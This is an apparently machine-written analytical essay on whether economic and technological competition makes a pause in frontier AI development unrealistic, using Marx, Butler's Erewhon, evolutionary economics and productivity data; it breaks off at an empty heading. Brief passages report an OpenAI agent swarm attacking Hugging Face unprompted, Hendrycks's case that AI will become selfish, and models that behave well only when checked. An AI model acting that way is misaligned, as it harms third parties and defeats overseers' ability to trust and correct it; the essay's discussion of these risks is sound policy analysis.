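# Whether economic and technological competition makes a pause in AI development unrealistic

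## What a pause would be, and the argument that competition rules it out

A pause in AI development would halt the training of AI models more capable than existing ones, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Researchers and public figures have called for a pause since 2023, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies supported a milder measure, a slowdown. A common reply is that competition makes a pause unrealistic, because a company or country that stops will lose its place to one that continues, and the technology will arrive anyway. The strength of this argument depends on what has to stop and who has to stop it.

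### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached. Today's frontier models are mostly large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of adjustable numerical values. In a training run, computers pass text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust those values until its output improves. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities and takes the most time and money, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Later stages train the model on particular kinds of task and shape its behaviour. A pause on training would still allow inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer questions.

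Few organisations can train a frontier model, because it takes computing on an industrial scale. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 specialised chips at one data centre in Texas. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reckons that they are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory with backing from the United Arab Emirates, puts the laboratory's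 model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What would stop, and who would stop it

People use the word "pause" for several different things. In the strict sense, it means that developers stop training more capable models until a set date or until a condition is met. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In practice the two can overlap. When Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks that November, it slowed down over the year and also stopped large-scale training of its next model for six weeks.

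A delayed release differs from a pause because the developer trains the model as planned and only the public has to wait. According to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), the US government invoked national security earlier in 2026 to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders. Such a delay protects the public from misuse of the model for a while, but it need not slow frontier development much, since the company can still use the model internally, including to help build the next one. A permanent ban also differs from a pause because it has no end date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a ban with a pause. According to Common Dreams (2026), it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human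 intellectual capabilities and halt advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

Pauses also differ in who stops. In a unilateral pause, one developer or one country stops by itself, but it can attach conditions. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to product work and alignment (getting models to act as people intend), and resumes training if the others do not follow. Such a company can also define the pause to suit its own teams, whereas a negotiated agreement could not suit every company's teams.

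In an agreed pause, rivals stop together. In October 2026, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty colleagues proposed that the United States and China both stop frontier training for perhaps ten years, each on condition that it could check that the other had stopped. Factories would switch to chips that run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. In a mandated pause, a law requires every developer it covers to stop. A pause can be both agreed and mandated. If the two countries made such a deal, their governments would have agreed to the pause, but OpenAI would be ordered to follow it.

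### The calls since March 2023

The best-known call for a pause is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in March 2023. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to agree on a pause that was public and verifiable and included "all key actors", and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. They said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols.

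No pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from pausing, and that he had never expected the letter to stop them.

In October 2025 the same institute launched a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Signatories describe the proposal differently. One, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, in a comment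 reprinted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). As worded, the prohibition could last much longer than the six months proposed in 2023, but it covers less, since it would allow models somewhat better than today's that fall short of superintelligence.

The calls of 2026 came from inside the industry and were more modest. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stressed that the signatories wanted only to prepare the means of slowing down and were not yet calling for a slowdown.

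Amodei made that call in September for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which he and others call recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation.

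### The argument in premises

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, give the fullest recent defence of the idea that competition determines how AI develops. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of technology. They write that any nation that declines to adopt AI will fall far behind, and that a developer can only choose between hastening the change and waiting for others to bring it about. Their subject is the automation of jobs, so using their reasoning against a pause requires one more step, about coordination. The argument then runs as follows.

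1. In industrial production, the newest and most effective systems displace the others.
2. Frontier AI is such a system.
3. So whoever abstains alone loses its place to rivals, and the technology comes anyway.
4. Nobody can hold all the rivals back at once.

Therefore a pause is unrealistic.

Both sides accept much of the third premise. The employees who signed the July letter wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and concluded that everyone must coordinate. Without the fourth premise, the first three make a fairly good case for a joint pause, so the argument against one depends mostly on the claim that nobody can hold all the rivals back.

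The third premise also combines two predictions, one about the company that abstains and one about the technology, and either could be true without the other. A leading company might lose many of its customers and still delay progress at the frontier by some months, if its rivals had been learning from its work. Or it might keep its customers because they are content with the models they have, while a rival builds the next model on schedule.

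The argument also blurs the difference between using a technology and building it. The first premise is most plausible for users, since a manufacturer that refuses the best machine on the market will suffer for it. But during a pause every manufacturer could go on using the best existing model, and if the pause covered everyone, no competitor would have a better one. Competition among users would still make the next model very profitable for whoever builds it, which is a reason to expect cheating.

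Barnett and colleagues believe that societies cannot forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, but they grant that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". A pause is a delay, so if they are right, a pause of six months or even ten years may still be possible, although a permanent ban is unlikely to work.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, objects that the thesis cannot be proved wrong. Whenever a society has left a technology undeveloped, he argues, the thesis's defenders can reply that the technology must not have been decisively important. The objection is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues do offer a test of sorts. They explain the absence of human cloning by the many decades it would take to produce benefits, and one can estimate in advance how long that would take. But someone has to make that estimate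 for frontier AI, and pointing out that a system is the newest is not a substitute.

### Four meanings of "unrealistic"

The claim that a pause is unrealistic is vaguer than the premises behind it. It may mean that a pause would ruin any single actor that tried it, and the first three premises support that meaning. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, points out that companies will hesitate to limit their models for fear of losing ground to competitors. But this worry applies only to unilateral pauses. An industry-wide pause raises nearly the opposite complaint, that it would favor the companies already ahead. Bellamy expects that whoever has the strongest model on the day of a freeze would dominate the market. In the same WKAR article, Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, says in a statement to the broadcaster NPR that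 a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage. If they are right, the leading companies have a commercial motive to want a general pause.

The argument can also mean that an agreement would not last. Each party would gain by secretly continuing development while the others paused, and each knows this is true of the others, so the agreement would collapse. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* presents this objection as the view that a pause, even if feasible in principle, has little hope in practice because the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other. Whether the objection holds depends on what each side thinks it would gain by being first.

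A pause might also be impossible to enforce if nobody could detect violations or respond to them. Whether that is the case depends largely on chips, buildings and inspectors. Fithian is fairly optimistic because it is hard to use 100,000 chips for months while pretending to do something else, and because all advanced chip production depends on equipment made by a handful of companies. He also acknowledges that verification tools are still in development. Good tools would help stabilize an agreement by letting each side prove its compliance, but they would not help a company that stops alone.

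Lastly, a pause may be unrealistic in the sense that it is politically unlikely at present. President Trump is the loudest opponent of a slowdown, according to WKAR, and Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have both refused to slow AI through regulation. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of his own proposal, though he adds that it could change within months if AI causes enough disruption. A pause that is unrealistic in this sense could therefore become realistic later. In September 2023 Tegmark explained why no company had stopped; three years later Amodei, Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all said they supported some kind of slowdown.

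In casual discussion, people often don't separate these meanings. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert suggests that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. This could mean that a slowdown would be harder to want, to keep to or to verify. Negotiators did conclude those treaties, so the comparison doesn't imply that a slowdown is impossible in any of these three senses.

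### Infeasible and undesirable

A pause is feasible if the people concerned could start and sustain it, and desirable if it would make the world better. These are separate questions, and people in the debate hold most of the possible combinations of answers. Tegmark wanted a pause in 2023 but did not expect one. Frosst opposes a coordinated slowdown because of what would happen if it worked. Looking back on the early calls to pause or slow down, Amodei raised an objection unrelated to competition. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about safety, so the extra time would have had little use.

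In his November essay, Amodei writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. The last two are reasons for not wanting a pause, and they would hold equally well if a pause were easy to arrange. The first is partly about feasibility, because he assumes that authoritarian states would carry on while others stopped, and partly about desirability, because he thinks the result would be bad. It would not apply to a pause that China had joined and that others could verify. So he gives a case against wanting a pause but rather little to show that one could not happen. He also says that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". He evidently thinks that his own company could stop alone,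 whatever the consequences for it, so "infeasible" must refer to a stop by everybody.

In the next sentence he asks for a slowdown. But an industry-wide slowdown needs much of what a pause needs, including rivals who hold back together and some way of checking that they do. One of his legislative principles would block the training of models past certain capability thresholds until safety measures catch up, which for a developer at such a threshold is a mandated pause. This law fails along with the pause if nobody can hold all the rivals back, and if somebody can, the case against a full stop needs another premise. Amodei had supplied one in September, in a passage that appears in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He argued that a country going from extremely fast progress to somewhat fast progress gives up relatively little, so rivals might accept it. That leaves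 open how much more each of them would give up in a full stop and whether they would ever accept that loss.

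## How competition selects among methods of production

The idea that the newest and most effective systems displace the others is much older than AI. Marx developed a version of it in the 1860s, and economists who shared few of his other views have kept its core. They disagree about how the displacement happens, which matters for a pause. A new method can displace older ones because firms copy it to survive or because firms that refuse to copy it fail, and either process can take from a few years to several decades.

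### The manufacturer with a cheaper method

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx imagines an industry in which each factory makes twelve articles a day. Each article uses sixpence of materials and sells for a shilling, or twelve pence. Each manufacturer spends six shillings a day on materials and five on wages, takes in twelve, and keeps one. Then one manufacturer finds a way to make twenty-four articles in the same working day. He has twice as many to sell, so he cuts his price to tenpence to win more of the market. He now takes in twenty shillings, spends seventeen, and keeps three.

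Marx leaves out the accounts of the rival who carries on as before, but one can work them out from his figures:

| Price of the article | Old method, 12 a day | New method, 24 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pence | 1 shilling profit | 7 shillings profit, if all of them sold |
| 10 pence | 1 shilling loss | 3 shillings profit |
| 9 pence | 2 shillings loss | 1 shilling profit |

At a price of tenpence, the rival takes in ten shillings a day and spends eleven, so he has to copy the new method or lose money until he closes. Once every factory has copied it, the price settles at ninepence and each manufacturer again makes a profit of one shilling. Marx writes that the first manufacturer's extra profit "vanishes" because the law that made him sell more cheaply, "acting as a coercive law of competition", forces the others to adopt the new method. Elsewhere in the book he calls such laws external, because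 they are market conditions that no manufacturer can change by himself.

The example supports the claim that a single firm cannot refuse a cheaper method, but it gives much less support to the claim that a whole industry cannot. Had all the manufacturers kept the old method, each would have gone on earning his shilling, and their customers would have lost out by still paying twelve pence instead of nine. But any one manufacturer could have tripled his profit by switching to the new method. Marx adds that if the article is something workers live on, cheaper production eventually lowers wages and raises profits in every trade. AI that cheapened most goods would have this effect, so employers as a class would forgo some profit in a general pause even if none of them lost business to a competitor.

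His chapter on the working day describes real manufacturers in this position. In 1863, twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the long hours but did not think they could shorten them by agreement among themselves. They felt the coercive law of competition every day and took it as a reason to ask for legislation.

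### The country that destroyed its machines

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have got rid of most of their machinery. It grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article Butler had published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. The novel's narrator, a traveller, translates parts of the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants. Its writer fears machines because of "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", and he wants to destroy the most advanced ones even though he admits that they are harmless in themselves.

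The treatise writer argues that machines can evolve even though they need people to reproduce them. Red clover needs bees to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system, and people play the same role for machines. They have a strong motive to do so, because a man who improves his machines grows rich, while one who neglects them or makes do with inferior ones suffers for it. Competition among people therefore determines which machines get bred, without anyone having to intend the long-run result.

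The Erewhonians respond by forbidding new inventions and destroying every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settle on after a long dispute over whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen. Because everyone gives up engines at the same time, no citizen becomes poorer than his neighbours by doing so, as he would have if he had acted alone. Erewhon is also protected by a mountain range, which keeps it out of reach of foreigners who still have engines. That protection is in doubt by the final chapter, when the narrator is back in London trying to raise money for an armed expedition to carry the Erewhonians off to work on sugar plantations in Queensland.

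### Selection without foresight

Marx's manufacturer knows that his method is cheaper and adopts it for that reason. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian argued that competition would select cheaper methods even if manufacturers did not know which they were. Firms cannot maximise their profits, because they do not know in advance what each course of action will bring. But some make money, through skill or luck, and those firms survive. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has filling stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the surviving traffic will be, even though the travellers did not plan their routes. Firms also imitate others that appear to be doing well, often without knowing which habits caused the success.

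If Alchian is right, persuading executives to slow down is not enough to relieve the competitive pressure. Even if the head of an AI company wants to slow down, the industry may speed up because customers and investors move to companies whose heads do not. This is the part of his theory that best supports the case against a pause.

Other parts of Alchian's argument give less support to the claim that a pause is unrealistic. In his account, a firm survives if it makes a positive profit, even if other methods would earn more. The pressure to adopt the best methods is therefore weaker where profit margins are wider. Which firms survive also depends on conditions, just as moving the filling stations in his example to another road would change which travellers get through. Alchian thought economists could predict which kinds of firm would survive a change in circumstances, such as a rise in wages,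 even when the firms themselves did not understand it. A new law is also a change in circumstances. If a government fined any company that trained a model above some limit by more than the model could earn, selection would favour companies that stayed below the limit, provided that the government could detect violations.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned this idea into a detailed model in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). On the blog From Poverty to Progress, *Innovation Is Not One Thing* sums up their approach as experiment by firms and selection by markets. That summary is accurate but omits routine, which slows the process down. In Nelson and Winter's account, a firm runs on routines, or settled ways of doing things, which play roughly the role of genes in biology. A firm keeps its routines as long as it is content with its profits. When profits disappoint, it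 searches for better methods, either by modifying its own or by copying another firm's. Firms with profitable routines invest and expand, which spreads those routines.

Nelson and Winter also simulated industries in which some firms paid for research and others only imitated, and the imitators could do well. So a new method may take over an industry without enriching the firm that introduced it. Likewise, even if the best AI system prevails, the first developer to build it may not, though people often treat these as a single claim. If followers can copy cheaply, a developer that pauses risks less than people who argue from competition suggest.

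### How long displacement takes

None of these accounts gives a speed. The replicator equation, which mathematical biologists use to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population, shows what the speed depends on. Suppose that an industry uses two methods, and that output made with the new one grows faster than output made with the old one by an amount Δ per year. The difference may arise because users of the new method expand or because other firms convert to it. If s is the new method's share of total output, then

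ds/dt = s(1 − s)Δ.

The new method's share, s, changes slowly when it is close to zero, because few producers use the new method, and when it is close to one, because few still use the old one. It rises fastest, at Δ/4 a year, when s is one half.

The equation is easier to solve using the ratio of new output to old, s/(1 − s), which grows exponentially at the rate Δ. A new method that starts with a 1% share has a ratio of 1/99, and it reaches half the market when the ratio is 1. The ratio therefore has to grow 99-fold, which takes ln(99)/Δ, or about 4.6/Δ, years. If Δ is 0.2 a year, this takes about 23 years, and the method has only about 7% of the market after the first ten. If Δ is 1 a year, it takes about 4.6 years.

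According to the equation, the better method is certain to win in both cases as long as Δ stays positive. But anyone considering a pause faces a very different problem if the old method will last another generation than if it will disappear within five years. Δ also doesn't measure how much better the new method is. A machine may do twice the work of its predecessor and still spread slowly if buyers have only just paid for the old one or have to retrain their staff.

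The equation also gives a rough price for pausing alone. Take a developer with 30% of a market, and suppose that its rivals gain on it at the rate Δ while it pauses and stop gaining when it resumes. These shares are only illustrations of the arithmetic:

| Length of the pause | Share left if Δ = 0.2 | Share left if Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 21% |
| 2 years | 22% | 5% |
| 10 years | 5% | almost none |

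How much a developer loses by stopping depends on the size of the disadvantage multiplied by the length of the stop. The claim that "whoever stops is replaced" is close to the truth in the bottom right-hand corner of the table but a large exaggeration in the top left. However, the calculation may understate the developer's loss. If a lead in AI helps a company build the next model sooner, as it would with recursive self-improvement, Δ grows during the pause and the rivals keep gaining after it ends.

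When s is zero, the right-hand side of the equation is also zero, whatever the value of Δ. Selection can therefore enlarge the share of a method that somebody already uses, but it cannot create a new method. In Marx's example, nothing can spread until one manufacturer has devised the improvement. For cheap inventions this delay hardly matters, because somebody in the thousands of workshops in a trade is bound to hit on the idea. But few organisations can build a frontier model, and a pause on training would act at this stage, before there is anything to spread. Competition still has an effect here, because the prospect of gains like the first manufacturer's three shillings makes people look for new methods. But this incentive acts on only a handful of companies, and governments can identify them, which they could never have done with every workshop in a trade.

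### From firms to states

Unlike firms, states mostly do not go bankrupt, so applying the argument to countries takes a further step. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, supplied one in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as an accusation, but Dafoe thought the view should be taken more seriously. He proposed a mechanism that could make it true, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete for wealth and military power. Those whose technologies and institutions bring them more of both tend to conquer, outgrow or intimidate the rest, or the rest imitate them in self-defence. Over time, this competition confines societies to a narrow set of paths, even if they would have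 preferred another.

Dafoe argues that determinists and their opponents, who stress human choice, can each be right under different conditions, most prominently at different scales of analysis. A historian who studies one laboratory over five years finds accidents, quarrels and decisions that could have gone the other way, while one who compares continents over five centuries finds that most of them ended up with firearms and railways. The mechanism also depends on competition, so it has little effect on a society whose rivals are weak or far away, as Erewhon's were.

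The condition of scale supports Barnett and colleagues' concession about delays. A six-month stop is tiny on the scale at which Dafoe's mechanism is plausible, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI for good would be fully exposed to it. A ten-year joint pause by the United States and China would fall between the two. It would be long enough for competitive pressure to build, but the two countries most able to apply it would both be bound by the agreement.

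Competition also selects rather weakly among states. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* counts empires and human societies among the marginal cases of natural selection, because they grow at different rates but do not reproduce in any clear way. AI has only two leading powers, which is hardly a population to select from, so much of the pressure on their governments must come from fear of what would happen to the country that fell behind. That fear may be well founded, but a government can revise its expectations when it gets new evidence, while a manufacturer losing money every day does not have that freedom.

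### One premise, two conclusions

The treatise writer in Butler's *Erewhon* argued that machines should be destroyed because they were evolving. People who now reason about AI in the same evolutionary terms disagree almost completely about what to do.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The systems differ from one another, some do better because of those differences, and developers copy the features of the successful ones. In his account, companies and armies that hand more of their work to AI will outdo those that hesitate, so the systems that spread will be the ones that take over the most human roles. Hendrycks expects these systems to become selfish, in the sense that they promote their own survival and influence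 at the expense of people. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or among partners who can return favours, and he doubts that either condition would hold between people and machines far more capable than they are. He concludes that people should restrain this selection pressure by designing the systems' motives with care, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

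The founders of Mechanize respond to much the same competitive pressure by joining the race to automate. Barnett and colleagues argue that technology follows a fixed course, citing cases in which people who had no contact arrived at the same inventions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a professional army, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. They also argue that inventions follow quickly once their ingredients exist. By their estimate, enough computing to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They see no merit in holding back if nobody can change where technology ends up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes an interview in which one of them, Tamay Besiroglu, said that he wanted a fully automated economy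 as fast as possible. They also have a financial motive. Fortune reports that the company describes its potential market as "absurdly large".

Hendrycks and Mechanize could agree on every step of the mechanism and would still disagree about whether the result is good and whether people can act together to change it. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-declared technological determinist, accepts that technology largely determines what a society is like, but objects that Mechanize's case for expecting a good outcome takes up a paragraph and a half and contains no evidence. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that the thesis ignores the possibility that humanity could become better coordinated, though he grants that it is not very coordinated now. His objection therefore helps the case for a pause only if coordination improves before the technology arrives, and he points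 to a trend without saying when that would happen.

In the most detailed reply to Mechanize, Drago accuses the founders of bad faith, saying they use determinism to excuse a choice. He calls their doctrine "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's teaching that God has decided who will be saved before anyone is born, and compares appealing to incentives with pleading that one was only following orders. He argues that people who truly thought an outcome inevitable would not need to work for it, and notes that Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about.

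The charge of inconsistency does not quite succeed, because one can believe that an outcome is certain and still work to have it sooner or to be the one who profits from it. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten the change. But if a small start-up can bring automation forward by working on it, then the date depends on how many capable people work on it, and a large group that stopped would push the date back, which is all a pause requires. Drago could still be right about blame even if a pause were impossible, since someone may be to blame for joining in something that would have happened anyway.

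Drago also disputes the history. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built a straight causeway more than sixty miles long, yet none of them used carts. The usual explanation is that they had no draught animals, but he points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. *No True Scotland* collects similar cases of premodern societies that developed in surprisingly different directions, and considers the objection that such cases may tell us little about the modern world. The objection has some force here. The missing carts show that people can leave a useful device unused for centuries, but AI companies study each other's releases within days and know what they would be giving up.

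Drago's better argument is that very few people can push the frontier forward. He cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and had to raise the offer by about half. On this account, Mechanize's essay is partly meant to recruit, since the company needs these scarce people to believe that their refusal would make no difference. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts, as Drago does not, that automation is inevitable, but it blames the loss of human agency on inequality, since some people's decisions count for far more than others'. If so, the few hundred people whose decisions count most in AI cannot easily claim that they have no choice. Some of them would have to stop together, however, because one researcher who leaves on principle is much easier to replace than fifty.

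### Domesticated and wild machines

In an 1863 article, Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Boudry and Friederich reverse the comparison. They accept that AI systems may satisfy Lewontin's three conditions, but regard these as a bare minimum for natural selection. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat it as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, organisms vary through random mutation, inherit their traits from one or two parents, and change in small steps.

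AI development departs from this pattern. Engineers introduce many variations on purpose, with some idea of their effects, and can replace a whole design at once instead of adjusting it gradually. Companies also borrow from competitors, so a trait can pass between systems that have no common ancestor, as genes sometimes do between bacteria. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as traits move more freely between lineages. They think the most important difference is that intelligent people direct the process, as they do when breeding dogs or cattle. Breeders let only a few animals reproduce, but for thousands of years they have selected for docility. If buyers want obedient AI, fierce competition among sellers could make AI more obedient.

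This is a serious objection to Hendrycks's prediction that AI will become selfish, but it depends on buyers being able to recognise obedience. A breeder soon finds out that a dog bites, whereas a customer may be unable to tell a reliable model from one that behaves well only when somebody is checking. Competition then rewards models for appearing reliable, whether or not they are. Boudry and Friederich themselves grant a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim, that very capable AI systems would pose a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

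The objection barely weakens the first premise of the argument against a pause. Breeders still competed after domestication, and a farmer whose neighbours had stronger oxen was under pressure to buy some, however gentle the oxen were. Similarly, a company could lose its customers to a rival whose AI was perfectly tame. The comparison does show, however, that people can control selection. Breeders set the standard for survival, which nobody does in the wild, and a government or a breeders' association can forbid them to breed from certain animals, though any such rule also has to cover breeders in neighbouring areas.

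## Whether the newest and most effective systems do prevail

Better methods tend to win, but worse ones survive beside them for years, and the surviving producer is not always the most efficient. Factories that make the same product get very different amounts of output from the same labour and materials, which would not happen if competition removed inferior methods quickly. The evidence on AI covers a much shorter period, and it differs between the companies that build models and the firms that use them.

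### Productivity gaps within one industry

Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviewed the research that economists had done on individual producers. They often measure total factor productivity, which is the A in

Y = A · F(K, L, M).

Here Y is a plant's output, and F combines its capital (K), labour (L) and materials (M) into one measure of input. If two plants use the same inputs, the one with the higher A produces more.

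Syverson's own figures come from the 1977 census of American manufacturers. He compared each plant only with others in its own narrow industry. Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012) gives saw-blade manufacturing as an example. The average gap in the logarithm of A between the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of an industry was 0.651, which means the better plant made almost twice as much from the same inputs (e^0.651 = 1.92). Other economists found average ratios above five to one in China and India.

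The productivity gaps between plants also last. When researchers use a plant's productivity in one year to predict its productivity in the next, they get a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, a plant that is 10% above its industry's average will, on average, be 7% above it a year later and a little under 2% above it after five years. Individual plants therefore lose their lead fairly soon, but the gap between the best and the worst stays wide. More productive plants are more likely to survive, and Syverson reports that this holds almost regardless of country, period or industry. So the first premise of the argument against a pause tends to be true, but a less effective method can stay in use for a long time.

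The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, found that plants' original answers to the US manufacturing census vary much more than the cleaned data researchers commonly use. Some of that extra variation may be reporting error, but the cleaning may also remove real differences. A is also a residual that covers everything researchers could not measure, so part of a good plant's advantage may be something its rivals cannot copy.

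### Selection by profit

Most such studies measure output by revenue, which mixes a plant's efficiency with the price it can charge. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) separates the two by choosing industries with data on both quantities and prices, such as ready-mixed concrete and white bread.

Suppose two bakeries each spend $100 on inputs. One bakes 120 loaves and sells them at 90 cents, taking in $108. The other bakes only 100 but has no competitor nearby, so it charges $1.15 and takes in $115. The second bakery is less efficient but more profitable, so it is more likely to survive. Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand affect survival separately, and that earlier work had understated both effects by combining them. They also found that young producers charge less than established ones, which had led earlier work to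 understate the advantage of newcomers. This favours the premise, since new plants were more efficient than they appeared when measured by revenue.

An AI company survives by making a profit or by persuading investors that it will. Having the best model helps with both, but so do cheap chips, long contracts and an existing product to put the model into. A developer that paused would keep those advantages for a while.

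### The delay between invention and use

Countries take far longer than firms to adopt new methods. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, although newer technologies spread faster. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopt a technology, but falling further behind in how much they use it.

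Almost none of the countries that adopted new technologies late disappeared, but the delay left them poorer. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries to differences in technology adoption. We cannot learn much about deliberate abstention from their figures, however, because most late adopters lacked money, skills or infrastructure and had not decided to wait. Their late adoption also did not stop others from developing the technology. The history of diffusion is therefore some evidence against the prediction that whoever abstains will be replaced, but not against the prediction that the technology will be developed anyway.

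### Lock-in and the keyboard

An inferior technology can also win outright when it becomes more valuable as more people use it, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Suppose that half of all buyers prefer technology A, which is worth 2 points more to them than B. The other half prefer B, which is worth 1 point more to them than A. Each purchase adds 0.1 points to that technology's value for everyone who buys later, and buyers arrive in random order. At first they all choose the technology they prefer. But once A is more than 10 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and once B is more than 20 ahead, even people who prefer A choose B. From then on every buyer makes the same choice, so the lead keeps growing. B takes over the market this way about one time in three, even though A is the better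 technology on average.

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriters jammed easily. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. According to David, it survived even though August Dvorak patented a faster keyboard in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments showing that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

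Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They pointed out that the Navy's report was poorly documented and that Dvorak had probably been involved in the experiments. A 1956 test for the US government found no case for retraining, and later ergonomic studies gave Dvorak's layout only a small advantage. If they are right, QWERTY was not much worse than the rival it beat. David later replied that his main point was that history influences which standard wins, whether or not the winner is inferior. The keyboard is therefore a poor example of a bad technology defeating a good one, but that doesn't refute Arthur's mechanism, which depends on how much users gain from choosing what others have chosen and how hard it is for them to switch.

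Many customers use language models through a standard software interface and can send the same request to a different company's model with little extra work. AI therefore supports the first premise better than typewriters did. A developer that paused alone also could not count on habit to keep its customers.

### Who leads, and for how long

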